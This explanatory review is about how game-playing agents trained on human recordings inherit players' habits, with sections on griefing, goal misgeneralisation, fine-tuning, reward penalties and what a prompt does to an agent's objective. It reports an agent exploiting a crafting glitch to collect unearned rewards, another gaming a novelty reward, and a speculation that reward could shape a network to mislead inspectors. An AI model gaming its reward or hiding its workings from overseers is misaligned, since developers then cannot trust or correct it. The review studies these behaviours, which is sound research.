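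These raids may be ordinary resource-gathering. A village has chests, fields of crops and houses made partly of wood, one of the main materials the contractors built with. Someone with ten minutes to build a house can save time by taking what is already there, and the game has no penalty for it. Hunting is also useful, since players need food to keep their hunger bar up, and Baker and colleagues describe the animals as hunted for food.

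The agent may also have raided more villages because it found more of them. Dividing the number of raids by the number of villages it entered would test this. Attacks on villagers would be better evidence of griefing than chest looting, because a villager drops nothing useful when it dies.

Training on the house-building recordings changed this agent's weights, and it had no prompt, so the increase in raiding doesn't show what happens when a user gives an unchanged agent a goal.

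### Harm that serves the prompt

Jucys and colleagues briefly tried STEVE-1, which does take prompts, and report that they easily got it to chop village houses. They give no rate but suggest that this type of behaviour might be common.

Many village houses contain the same logs as trees. If a user asks for wood and a house is the nearest source, chopping the house is a good way to follow the prompt. The earlier formula, which multiplies the unprompted probability of each act by the chance of reaching the goal afterwards, shows how much a prompt could encourage chopping houses. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 players standing in a village with no tree close by. "Getting wood" means getting it within ten seconds, the longest stretch in STEVE-1's training data.

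| Act | Unprompted probability | Chance of getting wood | Probability when prompted for wood | Prompted ÷ unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop logs out of a house | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| Loot a chest | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Punch a villager once and move on | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| Punch a villager to death | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk around | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The prompt makes chopping the house six times as common, while single punches fall only to three-quarters of their earlier frequency because a punch takes so little time. Killing a villager by hand takes about 20 punches, and a target in the game can take damage only about twice a second. A killing therefore takes the whole ten seconds, and no one who killed a villager got wood in time.

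Guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, would increase the damage to the house. With λ at 5, the agent in this example would chop the house more than 99.9% of the time. It would almost never punch a villager, so guidance would appear to make the agent safer in a test that measured only violence.

STEVE-1's training goals do little to discourage it from taking logs from a house. Each goal summarises less than a second of video, so a clip of someone breaking a log may look much the same whether the log is part of a tree or somebody's wall.

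### The wrong animal

STEVE-1 may punch the nearest animal when its prompt shows someone punching a cow. Lifshitz and colleagues don't say how often this happens.

The prompt asked STEVE-1 to punch an animal, so the punching isn't leftover behaviour, but the agent chose the wrong animal. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this error to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a situation unlike those in training. They think STEVE-1 can generalise in this way probably because of the MineCLIP embeddings that represent its goals. Such generalisation can be useful when there is no cow nearby and a similar animal will do, but it is harmful when the cow is there.

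The formula suggests why the agent would hit the nearest animal. If the embedding of a punched cow is close to that of a punched sheep, the prompt makes hitting either animal more likely by about the same factor. The choice between them then depends on the unprompted policy, which imitates players, and players who hit an animal usually hit one within reach. Stronger guidance wouldn't help, because it would raise both probabilities together.

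A better test for inherited aggression would use a prompt unrelated to animals, such as "collect seeds", and count how many animals the agent hits along the way. The team would also need to count how many of those hits were accidental, since an agent swinging at tall grass could easily hit a passing chicken.

### The villager under the leaves

In the most striking case of violence, described at the start of this report, VPT killed a villager in brown clothes. Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent recognised trees by superficial features, so they first looked for villagers standing under leaves in a village. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers, but they quickly ran away and it didn't keep up the attack.

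The researchers then trapped the villager with four invisible barrier blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. The agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes.

Several details suggest that the agent was treating the villager as a tree:

- It stopped attacking villagers that ran away. A player who wanted to hurt a villager would probably chase it.
- In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up and chopped the logs above, as it does with a real tree.
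- With two villagers under leaves, one on each side, it went to the left one in about half of roughly 100 runs and to the right one in about half. In several runs, it ignored both and ran to some trees further away.

The agent also gave a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a tree. When a real tree is directly in front of it, that probability is often above 99.99%. In a preliminary experiment, Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack that the agent gave a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. This wasn't a practical solution, because the agent later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

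Holding a villager still in the open, with no leaves or logs above it, would be a useful control. If the agent killed that villager just as often, the resemblance to a tree couldn't be the main explanation.

Jucys and colleagues describe the agent's killing of the villager as goal misgeneralisation. The term fits if training taught the agent to hit brown columns under leaves, a goal that leads it to trees in normal play. The agent may also have been seeking wood and mistaken the villager for a tree. Neither explanation requires the agent to have learned violence from players.

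The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of prompts. This version of VPT received no prompt, and it had spent more than 230,000 hours of game time in reinforcement learning, with rewards for the steps towards a diamond pickaxe. Collecting logs is the first of those steps, so the training created a strong incentive to attack anything that looked like a trunk.

The 30% figure applies only to a trapped villager, and an agent in an ordinary village would presumably kill villagers far less often. Jucys and colleagues studied a single trained agent and warn that retraining it from a different random start might change how it responds to the villager. They ask readers to treat experiments of this kind as anecdotes.

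### Learning from malicious players

Jelley and colleagues make the most direct claim about inherited malice, warning that imitation agents will pick up the behaviour of malicious players. They compare this to the toxic responses of language models that haven't been trained to avoid them.

The paper didn't measure malicious behaviour, and each run ended before the agent could meet opponents. The claim still follows from the cloning loss if the recordings contain malicious play and the network models it accurately. The recordings came from an online team game and weren't filtered by player behaviour, so they may well have included malicious play.

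VPT's training data probably contained much less of this behaviour, partly because the team dropped multiplayer videos. Restricting the footage to survival mode should also have reduced other kinds of destruction. In creative mode, players have unlimited blocks and explosives, so they can easily blow up a village. In survival mode, they have to gather the ingredients first, and attacking villagers can provoke the iron golems that guard them. Looting a village is still quick and yields useful items, so the survival-mode filter would do little to remove it.

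No one seems to have measured how much griefing was left in the footage. Baker and colleagues don't expect their models to have direct negative effects on society, but warn that later versions in other domains could end up "emulating inappropriate behavior".

If griefing is rare in the data, tests of the agent can easily miss it. Suppose one player in 1,000 who enters a village kills a villager for fun, and nothing on the screen predicts which players will. An exact imitator would do so on one visit in 1,000. Baker and colleagues ran VPT for 2,500 hours without a prompt. If it visited one village every five hours, it would make 500 visits, and there would be a 61% chance that none included such a killing. Researchers would need about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

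Training also does little to correct errors about behaviour this rare. Predicting a rate of one in 5,000 adds only about 0.0008 to a network's average loss per visit, and predicting one in 200 adds about 0.0024. The real agent could therefore grief much less or much more often than the players did.

Clumsiness could make a rare habit more common, just as a few random steps led the agent to start sightseeing in the earlier example. Suppose 1% of players are griefers, who hit a villager in 30% of encounters, while everyone else does so by accident in 0.3%. After one hit, the probability that the player is a griefer is about 50%, and after hits in two encounters it is 99%. An agent that hits villagers by accident more often than people do could therefore start playing like a griefer.

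Jucys and colleagues saw no sign of this, since their agent didn't pursue the villagers that ran away. But reinforcement learning had probably changed the agent's habits a lot, so an agent trained only by imitation might behave differently.

### Human judgements of harm

The organisers of one Minecraft competition explicitly told people not to cause harm. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes this competition, the 2022 MineRL BASALT contest, in which 63 teams built agents for four tasks that are hard to score automatically. Two of the tasks took place in a village. In one, the agent had five minutes to build a pen next to a house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it. In the other, it had 12 minutes to build a new house in the style of the village.

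The instructions for both tasks prohibited harming the village and gave three examples of harm: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. These examples cover more than griefing, since a player who takes a villager's sheep to fill the new pen harms the village even though the theft helps with the task.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) later published 3,049 comparisons from the contest in *BEDD*. Paid judges watched videos of two players attempting the same task, chose the better player and answered more detailed questions, including some about harm. The players were the top 13 teams' agents, two human experts, an agent that acted at random and a baseline agent, which the organisers had made by training VPT further on demonstrations of the tasks.

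Milani and colleagues compared the humans and the random agent in detail with the baseline and the top two teams' agents. No machine learning agent outperformed the humans on any of the factors they examined, so the judges didn't rate any of these three agents as less harmful than the humans, who were also much better at the tasks.

The judges' scores don't show why an agent caused harm. The winning team's agent used hand-written scripts for part of the work, including one that dug up or filled in uneven ground before building. If the agent dug up a farm, that script could be responsible. The second-placed agent searched the demonstrations for a similar scene and copied the player's actions for up to 128 steps, or about six seconds. If the player had been breaking a misplaced block, an agent copying those actions from slightly to one side could have broken a villager's wall.

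A low harm score can also be misleading, because an agent that never reaches the village can't damage it. Milani and colleagues expect the random agent to do well on avoiding harm but poorly on everything else, presumably because it accomplishes so little. To compare agents fairly, researchers would need to divide each agent's harmful acts by the time it spends near houses, animals and villagers.

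The baseline is the closest of these agents to a plain imitator, but it doesn't test prompting either, because it learned each task from demonstrations and never received the written instruction about harm. The demonstrations may have included some damage. Milani and colleagues count a demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, so a player could trample a farm, finish the pen and still be counted as successful.

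The dataset would still be a good starting point for measuring griefing under a prompt. It includes the judges' answers and written reasons for every comparison, and the team has published the starting worlds. Researchers could run STEVE-1 in the same villages, with no prompt and with prompts such as "collect wood", and ask judges to record each harmful act and whether it helped with the goal.

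## What further training removes that a prompt does not

A developer whose agent keeps picking flowers when told to collect wood can write a better prompt or turn up the guidance. The developer can also fine-tune the agent, which changes its weights through further training. One way is to have the agent copy new demonstrations from players who behaved as the developer wants. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays by itself and receives a numerical reward for what it achieves.

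### Choosing better players to copy

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same cloning loss as the original training, so it moves the agent towards the habits of the players in them. In the earlier wood example, players in a meadow picked flowers 20% of the time, and an ideal prompt for wood reduced the agent's rate to 14%. If the developer fine-tunes the agent on players who pick flowers 1% of the time, the loss is lowest when the agent also picks them 1% of the time.

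The result of fine-tuning depends on how the developer selects the demonstrations. If the developer keeps every player who got wood, these will be the same 280 out of 1,000 as before, 14% of whom started by picking a flower. Fine-tuning on their play would give the same policy as the prompt. To do better, the developer has to consider how the players got the wood, perhaps by keeping only the fastest.

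Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT on two sets of recordings. After fine-tuning on early-game videos, a subset of its own training data, the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but the team saw no new behaviours. When fine-tuned instead on the contractors' ten-minute house-building recordings, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks as the original. It also made wooden and stone tools, which the original never did.

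The house-building agent raided villages more often than the original VPT and kept many of the original's other behaviours. We don't have rates for those other behaviours, so we can't tell whether it picked fewer flowers.

If the baseline was the original VPT's 0.19 crafting tables an hour, the fine-tuned agent made about 40 an hour, over seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play and more than players usually need. It may have repeated the opening of a game for the whole hour, because its new demonstrations lasted only ten minutes. If so, fine-tuning exaggerated a habit of the players who recorded them, much as early versions of VPT exaggerated idleness.

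Old behaviours can survive further training because the new loss depends only on what the agent does in scenes from the new demonstrations. A new Minecraft world starts in the morning and has about ten minutes of daylight, so the house-building recordings probably included very little night. Training on them would have done little to directly change how VPT fights zombies in the dark. The fine-tuning was also brief, taking about six hours on 16 graphics processors, compared with about nine days on 720 older ones for the original training.

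### Three exits in *Bleeding Edge*

Jelley and colleagues measured how each stage of further training changed which of three launch pads their *Bleeding Edge* agent went to. Before fine-tuning, the agent reached one of the pads in 56% of its runs and favoured the middle one.

The researchers think the failures in the other 44% of runs were probably due to differences between the recordings and the test, so they weren't necessarily the result of human habits. For example, the recordings included all 13 of the game's characters, but the test used only one. The agent also started each test without any earlier frames as context.

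The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on 300 successful recordings of the test character, 100 for each pad. After this training, the agent reached a pad in 89% of runs, took more direct routes, and used the three pads more evenly. The recordings didn't favour the middle pad, so training on them weakened the agent's preference for it.

One useful behaviour survived fine-tuning even though none of the 300 recordings contained it. When the fine-tuned agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned around and went back to the pad. An agent trained only on the 300 recordings kept running into the wall. The fine-tuned agent had presumably learned to turn back from the original 9,875 hours of play. An unwanted habit could survive in the same way.

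Next, Jelley and colleagues tried to make the agent use a single pad. They recorded 2,400 of its runs and used 1,000 of them to train a reward model, a network that scores runs. The preferences came from a simple rule that ranked runs reaching the chosen pad first, runs reaching another pad second, and runs reaching no pad last. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher, which penalised detours. The agent then played 9,600 more episodes, about a day of game time, while reinforcement learning made the actions in high-scoring runs more likely.

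This worked well for the left pad, but when the researchers chose the right pad, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The agent started on the right side of the island in half of its episodes, but before this stage, only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad had begun there. The training therefore had almost no successes from that side to reinforce.

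The earlier fine-tuning had made this problem worse by reducing the variety of the agent's routes. When the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning to the original agent, it learned the two directions more evenly, but it learned more slowly and was less successful in the end.

The researchers solved the problem by training the agent to copy the highest-scoring 20% of runs before starting reinforcement learning. This step let them train one agent to go left and another to go right. The agents reached a pad in nearly 100% of runs, with almost no unwanted exits, and the researchers describe them as effectively fully aligned with the chosen direction.

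An ideal prompt might also have stopped the agent from taking the other exits. A player who takes the middle pad doesn't reach the left one, so the earlier formula gives that choice zero probability under a prompt for the left pad. The agent could still take detours on the way to the left pad, but ranking runs by their length penalises them. The study didn't include a prompted agent, so it can't show how large this advantage over prompting is.

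### What a detour costs

Reinforcement learning can penalise detours even when nobody ranks the runs by length. Baker and colleagues rewarded VPT for each item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe, in ten-minute episodes. They used a discount factor of 0.999, so each step of delay reduced the value of a future reward by 0.1%. A five-second detour takes 100 steps and reduces the value of all later rewards by 9.5%. Hindsight relabelling discourages the same detour in a prompted agent only if the detour makes players less likely to reach the goal within the recorded stretch.

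Reinforcement learning can also compound the effect of a small difference in reward over many rounds of training. Suppose an agent picks flowers on 20% of its choices, and each flower reduces its later reward by 9.5%. Training the agent once to copy its own runs, with more weight on those that earned more, reduces flower-picking only to about 18%. If the agent keeps playing and training on its new runs, flower-picking falls to about one choice in 600 after 50 rounds. In practice, this might take longer, because luck also affects the reward in each episode and can hide the small amount lost to a short detour.

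### A penalty for departing from human play

Baker and colleagues deliberately slowed this process. They added a penalty for departing from the policy that VPT had before reinforcement learning. In simplified form, training maximised

$$\text{expected reward} - \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{before}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

where ρ sets the weight of the penalty, which again uses the KL divergence. A closely related penalty makes rewarded training mathematically equivalent to conditioning on a goal, which bears on whether a prompt changes an agent's objective.

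The team wanted to protect skills that had not yet earned any reward. For instance, VPT had trained on videos of players using furnaces, but the agent couldn't benefit from this until it had learned to gather the materials. Without a penalty, learning to chop trees could change the weights and erase what the network had learned about furnaces.

The penalty preserves habits as well as skills. Suppose VPT originally picks a flower in 20% of its choices and chops a tree in the rest. The table shows the flower-picking rate that maximises the formula above, depending on whether picking a flower reduces the agent's reward.

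| Penalty weight ρ | Flower costs nothing | Flower costs 0.1 units of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 14% |
| 0.027 | 20% | 4.4% |
| 0 | Any rate is equally good | 0% |

If the flower habit doesn't reduce reward, the penalty keeps it at exactly its old rate. Baker and colleagues intended this because they wanted the agent to act as it had before, instead of pressing keys at random, when all actions seem equally valuable. Human-like behaviour is more likely to lead to new situations. Even when the habit does reduce reward, this penalty, like the one in *Optimus-2*, prevents it from disappearing completely.

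The two weights in the table come from VPT's training. A high weight stopped the agent from learning to get the reward, and a low one failed to protect its skills. The team therefore started the weight, ρ, at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. They expected this to let the agent eventually maximise the reward, even if that meant moving far from its earlier behaviour. But after about 4,000 rounds, ρ was still about 0.027, or 14% of its starting value, so the agent still had some incentive to keep its old habits when training ended.

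When the team removed the penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 episodes. It obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before reinforcement learning. The team think it lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was getting better at obtaining these early items.

With the penalty, the agent did far better. The next table compares it with human players who had the same objective.

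| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

This agent started from the version of VPT fine-tuned on early-game videos. An agent that started with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Human habits evidently gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point, so removing them all before this training would have been a mistake.

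### Habits that survived the reward

After reinforcement learning, the agent played very consistently. Jucys and colleagues report that it starts an episode by going to the nearest tree, chopping four logs and then crafting. They didn't count flowers or detours, but this routine leaves much less room for wandering than VPT's unprompted play does.

The agent didn't do everything that Baker and colleagues tried to encourage. Making every item on the list takes five logs, but they rewarded up to eight because spare logs are useful. They also rewarded the agent for obtaining torches, which light caves and keep enemies from appearing. The agent rarely collected the extra logs or placed any torches.

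An inherited habit could explain this, if players tend to start crafting as soon as they have enough wood. Ignoring the extra logs may also have earned the most reward. The three logs were worth a total of 0.375, but chopping them takes at least nine seconds, and that delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about 16%. They would therefore not be worth chopping if the agent could expect more than about 2 units of discounted reward from what it did next. Planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe come soon afterwards and are together worth up to 4. The agent earned reward for having torches, but no direct reward for placing them.

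Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs at the start of an episode to make a crafting table. It ran around for a while, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse and dropped them. Then it went off to chop trees. It seems to have been following its usual routine even though it no longer needed to.

The agent threw away its logs on the first attempt, before the researchers had started recording. They then had to run more than 500 episodes before they saw it happen again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs and carried on with the task. The researchers could easily have concluded from the first episode that the agent always does this, or from the next 500 that it never does.

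Dropping the logs may not have been a human habit. The agent had played about 1.4 million episodes in which it started from scratch and had to collect wood first, so reinforcement learning could have created the routine or strengthened it. Repeating the test on VPT as it was before reinforcement learning would have helped separate these explanations, but Jucys and colleagues didn't do this.

They also gave the agent an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The diamond gave about 20 times the reward of a log. The agent went for the tree on the first run and the diamond on the second. Two runs are far too few to estimate how often the agent follows habit instead of the larger reward.

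### Habits that the reward created

Reinforcement learning can also give an agent a bad habit that players had no reason to develop. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising incidents from AI research, describes a glitch that VPT learned to exploit. If a player clicks an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears among their possessions although they haven't crafted it. The item is useless to a player, but the reward function counted it as real, and the agent learned to collect rewards for items it hadn't made.

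This happened when reinforcement learning started from the original VPT, but not when it started from the early-game version. The researchers attribute the difference to the early-game version's already strong habit of crafting properly. Real tools let it reach later items with larger rewards, which fake ones did not. The human habit therefore seems to have kept the agent from learning a worse one.

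The two accounts of this agent differ on how much damage the glitch did. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent trained from the original VPT failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe, and that the researchers mainly blamed fake crafting. Baker and colleagues report that the same kind of agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, which requires working pickaxes. They say it got no further because the original VPT so rarely smelted iron. The accounts may refer to different training runs.

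On video, an agent's response to a reward can look like a human player admiring the view. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent playing *Pokémon Red* that received a reward whenever the screen looked new. Its developer, Whidden, wanted it to explore the game world, but it stayed in the starting town, where moving water, animated flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. He fixed this by raising the amount of change needed for a reward.

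A prompt is less likely to create habits like these, because an act that players almost never perform usually stays rare when the agent is prompted. Reinforcement learning can make such an act common if the agent tries it a few times and gets a reward.

### Comparisons in newer game agents

Reinforcement learning is still less common than imitation in these agents. According to *GROW* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for open-world games, most agents built on vision-language models still depend heavily on imitation.

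Liu and colleagues compared three Minecraft agents built on the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The agent trained on human play completed 31.5% of tasks. HiSTEVE, which was trained on data derived from human play and also with reinforcement learning, completed 37.4%. The third agent, which was trained without reinforcement learning to copy 26.9 hours of play by scripted programs, completed 45.9%.

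These results suggest that choosing a better demonstrator can help more than adding a reward. But the agents also differed in how much data they used and how they trained, so we can't attribute the six-point gap between the first two to reinforcement learning alone. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) also describes adding scripted examples of crafting and smelting to VPT's gameplay data, so HiSTEVE's demonstrations weren't entirely human.

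HiSTEVE also differs from VPT in that its imitation training gave it an instruction and only a single frame. An agent that can't see its own recent wandering should be less likely to keep wandering for long. The comparison by Liu and colleagues can't test this, because they reported how often the agents finished their tasks and not what they did on the way.

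## Whether a prompt changes the agent's objective or only its context

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting does not change an agent's weights, yet the same agent digs when prompted for dirt and chops when prompted for wood. Researchers disagree about whether the prompt gives the agent a new objective or only more context about its situation. An agent that stops for flowers is falling short if the prompt sets its objective, but if the prompt is only context, the agent is still predicting what players do and stops because some of them do.

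### Three meanings of "objective"

Some of the disagreement is about the word "objective". People use it for the loss that engineers minimise in training, for the reward that best explains how an agent behaves, and for a part of the network that represents a goal and steers the agent's actions.

A prompt can't change the training loss. STEVE-1's loss measured how well the agent predicted players' actions, and training was over before any user typed a prompt. If "objective" means the training loss, then every prompt is only context. But the loss only describes how engineers set the weights, and the finished network may or may not contain anything that works like a goal.

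The reward that best explains behaviour can change with the prompt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can justifiably ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. For a single choice among *n* actions, their score is

$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

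Here π is the agent's actual policy, and π_β is the policy of an imaginary goal-seeker. The goal-seeker chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the action's expected value for the goal, so a higher β makes it more competent. The score is how much better the goal-seeker predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse can walk towards some cheese or away from it. If it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always walks towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

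The next table applies the score to the earlier wood example, which has four options and therefore a maximum score of 1.39.

| Agent | Probability of chopping | Goal-directedness towards wood |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Prompted for wood | 0.43 | 0.076 |
| Prompted for wood, guidance with λ at 5 | 0.995 | 1.35 |

The prompt raises the score about 11-fold, but only to 5% of the maximum. The unprompted agent chops slightly less often than a random agent would, and this gives it a tiny score because the measure counts consistent avoidance of a goal as well as pursuit of it.

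The score also depends on which goal we test. MacDermott and colleagues point out that to measure how goal-directed an instruction-following agent is, we have to include its instruction in the goal. Someone who watches the agent only under the wood prompt would say that its goal is to get wood, but someone who watches it under many prompts could explain all of its behaviour with the single goal of doing whatever the prompt names. On that description the objective never changes, and the prompt is a fact the agent needs to pursue it, like the address a passenger gives a taxi driver. So even people who ascribe goals based on behaviour can treat the prompt as context.

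In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reply to MacDermott and colleagues that no such score is objective, partly because goals can be more or less detailed. A tennis player who wants to win the match will often play the same way as one who wants to win it within a certain number of minutes. Likewise, an agent that stops for a flower and then gets wood could be bad at pursuing wood or good at pursuing wood with a flower on the way.

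MacDermott and colleagues also describe a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The agent on the open plain was in the same position. Their measure gives such an agent zero, but they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

The remaining meaning concerns the inside of the network. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) lists two properties of a goal representation. It controls behaviour by directing an agent towards acts likely to achieve the goal, and it combines with other representations in ways that relate systematically to behaviour. For example, a rat that wants the big yellow cheese and the small blue one should behave differently from a rat that wants the big yellow cheese and the small pink one. STEVE-1's goal embedding arguably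 has the first property, since changing it changes what the agent does. A team could test for the second by combining familiar goals in unfamiliar ways and checking whether the agent's behaviour combines accordingly.

### The prompted policy as a reward with a cost

An ideal imitator's prompted policy is the unprompted policy times each act's chance of leading to the goal. The same policy also comes out of a calculation about rewards. Suppose an agent earns log *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*) for taking action *a*, so that actions more likely to lead to the goal earn more. It also pays a cost equal to the KL divergence of its policy from the unprompted policy. It then tries to maximise

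$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(g \mid o, a) - \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a \mid o)}$$

The two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{p(a \mid o)\, p(g \mid o, a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The product on top equals *p*(*g* | *o*) *p*(*a* | *o*, *g*), by the identity from which the earlier formula was derived. Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \log p(g \mid o) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi,\; p(\cdot \mid o, g)\big)$$

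The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π is the prompted policy and positive otherwise, so the prompted policy is the only one that maximises *J*.

In the meadow, the numbers work out as follows:

| Policy | Expected reward | Cost of departing from habit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Prompted for wood | −1.14 | 0.13 | −1.27 |
| Always chop | −0.51 | 1.61 | −2.12 |

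Always chopping earns the most reward, but the penalty for giving up every other habit is larger than the extra reward. By this standard, the prompted agent is right to pick flowers 14% of the time.

Guidance multiplies the reward by 1 + λ and leaves the penalty for departing from habit unchanged. The same steps then lead to the guided policy derived earlier. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the general result, with a weight β on the penalty. Guidance corresponds to a β of 1/(1 + λ), so setting λ to 5 reduces the penalty's weight relative to the reward to one sixth.

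*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the same connection for language models. It considers training that maximises a reward *r* minus β times the divergence from the original model. The optimal result is the original model's probabilities multiplied by exp(*r*/β), which is how Bayes' rule would update the original model if the reward were evidence. VPT's reinforcement learning uses a similar penalty, but takes the divergence in the opposite direction, so this result doesn't apply to it.

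The habits can also be treated as part of the reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that any uneven starting policy can be included in the reward function, which leaves an agent that starts with no preference among actions. Such an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In the meadow, wandering would earn 0.92 more than picking flowers, before adding any reward for wood.

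An ideal imitator prompted for wood therefore fits at least three descriptions. It could be a predictor with new context, an agent whose objective is to get wood with a penalty for departing from habit, or an agent whose objectives include both getting wood and wandering. All three give the same probabilities for its actions, including the leftover behaviour. Even making a stone pickaxe when the prompt names a wooden one fits each description equally well.

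The reward in this derivation is odd, however, because it uses the *players'* chance of reaching the goal. An agent that only wanted wood would care about its own chance, which could be higher if it didn't intend to stop for flowers later. The derivation shows that the behaviour fits some objective, which is roughly "do what players did before they got wood".

### Choosing a player who has other interests

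The prompt may also work by selecting which kind of person to imitate, as in the earlier example of sightseers and workers. Someone who wants wood usually wants other things too, such as a nice view or some flowers for the house. If *k* stands for a kind of player, the prompted policy is

$$p(a \mid o, g) = \sum_k p(k \mid o, g)\, p(a \mid o, g, k)$$

If the prompt changes only the agent's context, the agent acts as people who tend to get wood would, and picking flowers is part of the behavior it imitates rather than an interruption.

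This formula only splits the same probabilities differently, so it makes the same predictions about an exact imitator. But it suggests a pattern to look for in a real agent. If flower-picking belongs to a character, it should appear with that character's other habits and persist through the episode. An agent with a single goal and an independent chance of a slip at each step would not show this pattern.

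In *Why is prompting hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied prompts as evidence in a much simpler setting, using networks trained to predict coin flips. In one experiment, half of the coins landed heads 20% of the time and the other half 70%, and each training sequence came from one coin. The researchers then looked for the short run of flips that, used as a prompt, would best make the network predict flips as if they came from a 70% coin.

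The best prompt for the 70% coin is all heads, rather than a run with about 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 70% one by 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.375. The odds are about 525 to 1 after five heads, but only about 56 to 1 after four heads and a tail. The predictor uses the prompt as evidence about which coin is in use. If it treated the prompt as an instruction, it would produce only heads after seeing five heads.

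An agent that treats prompts as evidence would probably have the same quirk. The best prompt for wood might be a clip of something only a dedicated woodcutter would do, rather than a typical clip of someone getting wood. STEVE-1's better results with its longer dirt prompt support this only weakly, because that prompt also described the task more fully.

Wenliang and colleagues also asked for 60% heads, a rate that neither coin has. The length of the best prompt then varied with no obvious pattern. They explain that the prompt's effect was short-lived because the predictor kept updating on the flips that followed. A game agent's own wandering could outweigh its prompt in the same way, as in the sightseer example. STEVE-1 receives its goal at every step, so the prompt at least always remains part of its input.

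### Arguments about predictors and goals

Some AI alignment researchers treat prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of conditioning the same predictor. A prompt fixes part of the input. Training with a reward and a KL penalty can approximate any prompt by giving a very large reward to sequences that contain the prompt's words. It can also, in principle, impose conditions that are hard to express in a prompt, such as "play in which no villager gets hurt". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that such training approaches a Bayesian update of the original model, but adds that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training early.

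Korbak and colleagues go further and call reinforcement learning a mere "redescription" of what this kind of training does. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty makes a model repeat only its few best outputs, while methods that minimise a divergence without a reward work well. They conclude that the training succeeds because it minimises a divergence.

This is a good argument about training methods, but it doesn't settle what a prompted agent is doing, because the algebra lets us describe reward-seeking with a penalty as conditioning or the reverse.

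The equivalence also applies to an ideal result that real training may not reach. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) reports that language models given new information in a prompt can draw logical inferences that they don't draw after standard fine-tuning on it. With special preparation, fine-tuning recovered some of this ability, and occasionally all of it. Two methods that are equivalent in theory can therefore produce models that behave differently in new situations. A reward can also have more than one interpretation. A language model rewarded for cheerful text might learn to predict text from a kinder world, or from a world where gloomy writing is illegal.

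A stronger claim is that a pure predictor stays neutral between goals whatever its prompt. The training loss scores each prediction on its accuracy, so if the network started to predict a less likely action because it would help bring about some later result, the loss would rise and training would correct it. On this view, an agent prompted for wood simulates a player who wants wood, but the agent itself wants nothing, just as the laws of physics can produce a greedy person without being greedy.

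People who hold this view expect the distinction to matter even when two networks give the same outputs. Suppose one network learned a behaviour from reward and another learned to copy the first one's outputs. The reward may have shaped the first network's inner workings to mislead anyone inspecting them, while the copy was under no such pressure. Critics reply that both networks take actions with the same expected effects, including any harm, and they ask what anyone could do with the copy that they couldn't do with the original.

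The neutrality argument is convincing about the training loss, but it doesn't rule out a goal inside the network. A network that predicts a player well may have to represent what the player wants. When the prompt stays the same throughout an episode, that representation could steer every action, which is most of what people mean by having a goal.

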